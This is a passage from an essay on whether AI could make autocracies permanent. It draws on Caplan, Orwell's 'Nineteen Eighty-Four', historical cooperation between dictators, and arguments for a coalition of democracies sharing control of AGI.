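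Caplan recalls in Econlib (2008) that he gave a 5% chance to a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and then lasting at least a thousand more. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 1 in 20,000 a year. He calls the estimate guesswork and says he has never lost sleep over it. But by his own reasoning, AI that could carry out a dead ruler's wishes should raise the figure, because it might solve the problem of succession.

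People under a world government would lose other protections too. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out that they could not emigrate, and that even a democratic world government might fall to a totalitarian movement in a crisis, though it puts the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of such a government's creation at far less than 50%. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that freer countries often inspire reform elsewhere, as Spain and Portugal probably did in Latin America in the 1980s.

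### Orwell's three superstates

Rival states can survive and still do nothing to help one another's subjects. George Orwell imagined such a world in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), where a forbidden book explains how the ruling party keeps power. According to that book, a ruling group can fall only if foreigners conquer it, the masses revolt because it governs so badly, a strong and discontented middle group emerges, or the rulers lose the confidence and will to govern.

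In the forbidden book in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, conquest no longer threatens the rulers because three superstates, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, divide the world and are so evenly matched that two together could not defeat the third. Each has nearly all the raw materials it needs. They fight constantly over the territory between them but never invade one another's heartlands. Automation would also remove much of the danger that the masses and the middle group pose to a ruler. He might still lose his nerve or change his mind, and the book treats the rulers' own attitude as decisive in the end.

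The book says war once kept rulers in touch with reality. A government could say what it liked about religion or politics, but its guns had to work, and a country that ignored facts sooner or later lost its independence. Once no country can lose, this check disappears. The three governments need only match one another's low level of military technology and prevent starvation on an inconvenient scale. Otherwise they can do as they please. Their endless conflict keeps their people frightened, and so they "prop one another up, like three sheaves of corn". Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6* reprints the passage with Caplan's comments.

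An automated autocrat would have even fewer obligations than Orwell's rulers. He would still have to keep up with his rivals' weapons, but his people's starvation would not inconvenience him if he didn't need their work and his police could contain the unrest.

A novel is not evidence that such a world could exist. *Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability* warns that the book has led people to assume that dictatorships are stable, although Orwell's own predictions were often wrong. For example, he expected British democracy to disappear during the Second World War. Caplan, replying to readers on Econlib, thinks Orwell was wrong to believe that the Soviet system would be good at perpetuating itself after its revolutionary generation died. The novel is more useful as an analysis of incentives. Makovi (2015) reads it this way in *George Orwell as a Public Choice Economist*,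 arguing that Orwell was investigating which political systems give rulers reasons not to abuse their power.

The stalemate itself is questionable. In the novel, the superstates fight a nuclear war in the 1950s and then stop using the bombs without a formal agreement, because their leaders see that a few more would destroy organised society. Caplan finds this the least plausible part of the story. The first leader to suggest stopping would look like a traitor, and each side would expect the other to cheat. A stalemate seems more likely to arise as it did in the Cold War, when the nuclear powers avoided direct war with one another without first fighting a nuclear war.

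Two superstates might also join forces against the third, though the second strongest may do better to keep the weakest alive as a possible ally. Suppose the three have strengths of 40, 35 and 25. If the two strongest destroy the weakest and divide its territory equally, the second strongest is left alone with a neighbour that is still stronger. Brian Kennedy makes a similar argument in a reader's comment on Part 4 of the same Econlib series.

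Orwell's balance also depends on stagnation. Science has almost ceased in Oceania, so no superstate can outgrow the others. Under Davidson's equation, with *k* still at 0.001, a country that starts at 34 would, after 29 years, be more than three times as large as one that starts at 33. If AI makes growth accelerate like that, a balance between automated autocracies could last only if they kept copying one another's technology. The balance would be much easier to maintain once progress had slowed everywhere, perhaps because nothing important was left to invent.

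### Would automated autocracies help one another?

Autocrats have often helped one another against their own people while remaining rivals. From 1975 the security services of Chile, Argentina and several neighbouring countries tracked down and killed exiles together in a campaign called Operation Condor. Chile and Argentina cooperated in this despite a dispute over three islands that nearly led to war in December 1978, by which time both were military dictatorships. The danger of war did not make either government treat its opponents better.

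Rulers have also sent troops to save one another. In 1849 Tsar Nicholas I of Russia sent almost 200,000 soldiers to help the Austrian emperor crush a revolution in Hungary, partly because he feared that it would spread to Poland. Russia and its allies sent about 2,500 soldiers to Kazakhstan during an uprising in January 2022. Autocrats whose police were machines would have less need for such help and less reason to offer it, since a revolution in a neighboring country would not threaten them.

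Autocrats could still help one another by trading spare parts, sharing surveillance software and sending back people who fled. European rulers used to shelter one another's exiles partly because skilled refugees were useful. If machines did the skilled work, an automated autocrat would lose nothing by returning refugees and might get something in exchange. The Volokh Conspiracy warns that a world government would help states form a cartel to avoid competing for people, but a few autocrats could form one without a world government. People who fled would then be safe only in countries outside the cartel.

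AI might make such agreements easier to keep. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise between them, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. Any group of states could do this, including democracies that wanted to keep the peace. Several autocrats could also use it to guarantee one another's borders and rule, so that none had to fear invasion by the others. Each would first have to be sure that the shared system had no hidden loyalty to one of the others.

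Without such a guarantee, agreements between autocrats tend to be fragile. Hitler and Stalin divided Poland in 1939, and the Soviet police handed over German communists who had taken refuge in Moscow. Less than two years later, Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Despite Nicholas's earlier help, Austria threatened in 1854 to join the war against him. Automated autocrats would have another reason to betray one another if growth was accelerating, since even a small advantage might soon become decisive.

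The end of such an alliance would not necessarily help the people living under it. If one automated autocrat conquered another, the loser's subjects would get a new ruler with a larger army. Conquest by another autocrat can improve people's lives. Cambodians were much better off under a less murderous dictatorship after Vietnam rescued them from the Khmer Rouge. But any improvement would depend entirely on what the conqueror was like, because the conquered population would have nothing to bargain with.

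### Stopping a tyranny by concentrating power

An autocracy's opponents could try to outgrow it first. The United States and its allies might build AGI together, keep it from hostile dictatorships and become too strong for those dictatorships to challenge. But their lead would be just as dangerous if somebody seized control of it. Caplan warns that people who want to unite the world against some catastrophe should consider whether unification is the greater threat.

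*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes a similar argument about Bostrom's suggestion that only a powerful global government could protect civilisation if a future invention made civilisation very easy to destroy. It argues that even if the world is that vulnerable, giving one government so much power would probably increase the overall risk of a permanent catastrophe.

Suppose each of five equally strong governments independently has a 5% chance of falling to an autocrat this century. The chance that at least one falls is 23%, but the chance that all five do is about one in three million. If a single government ruled the world and faced the same risk, there would be a 5% chance that everyone lived under the autocracy. Concentrating power would make tyranny less frequent but much harder to escape or overthrow.

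A coalition that really shared control could have much of the safety of separate governments. If an autocrat had to take over at least three of the same five members to control their joint project, the chance would fall from 5% to about 0.1%. *AGI and World Government* argues for a coalition of democracies over a project run by a single country, mainly because the other members can resist if one becomes authoritarian. It argues for democracies over a union of all countries partly because of a survey in which 64% of respondents across 24 countries approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project.

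These figures overstate how safe a coalition would be. The same economic crisis could bring authoritarians to power in several member countries at once, as the Depression did in the 1930s. A member might also seize the project by force if all the data centres were on its territory. Spreading the data centres and the armed robots among the members would make that harder, but the project would be slower and more expensive to run.

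The Forethought note also suggests fixing the members' voting shares, because otherwise a country could gain control by creating millions of digital citizens. It further suggests that the first arrangement expire after a set number of years, so that the members have to negotiate a new one. Expiry would help only if the most powerful member at that point still had to accept the result.

A coalition like this would alarm the countries it left out, which might steal its models or bomb its data centres before it became too strong. The note therefore recommends giving those countries a large share of the benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty. If one of them was an automated autocracy, the coalition would be promising not to remove its ruler.
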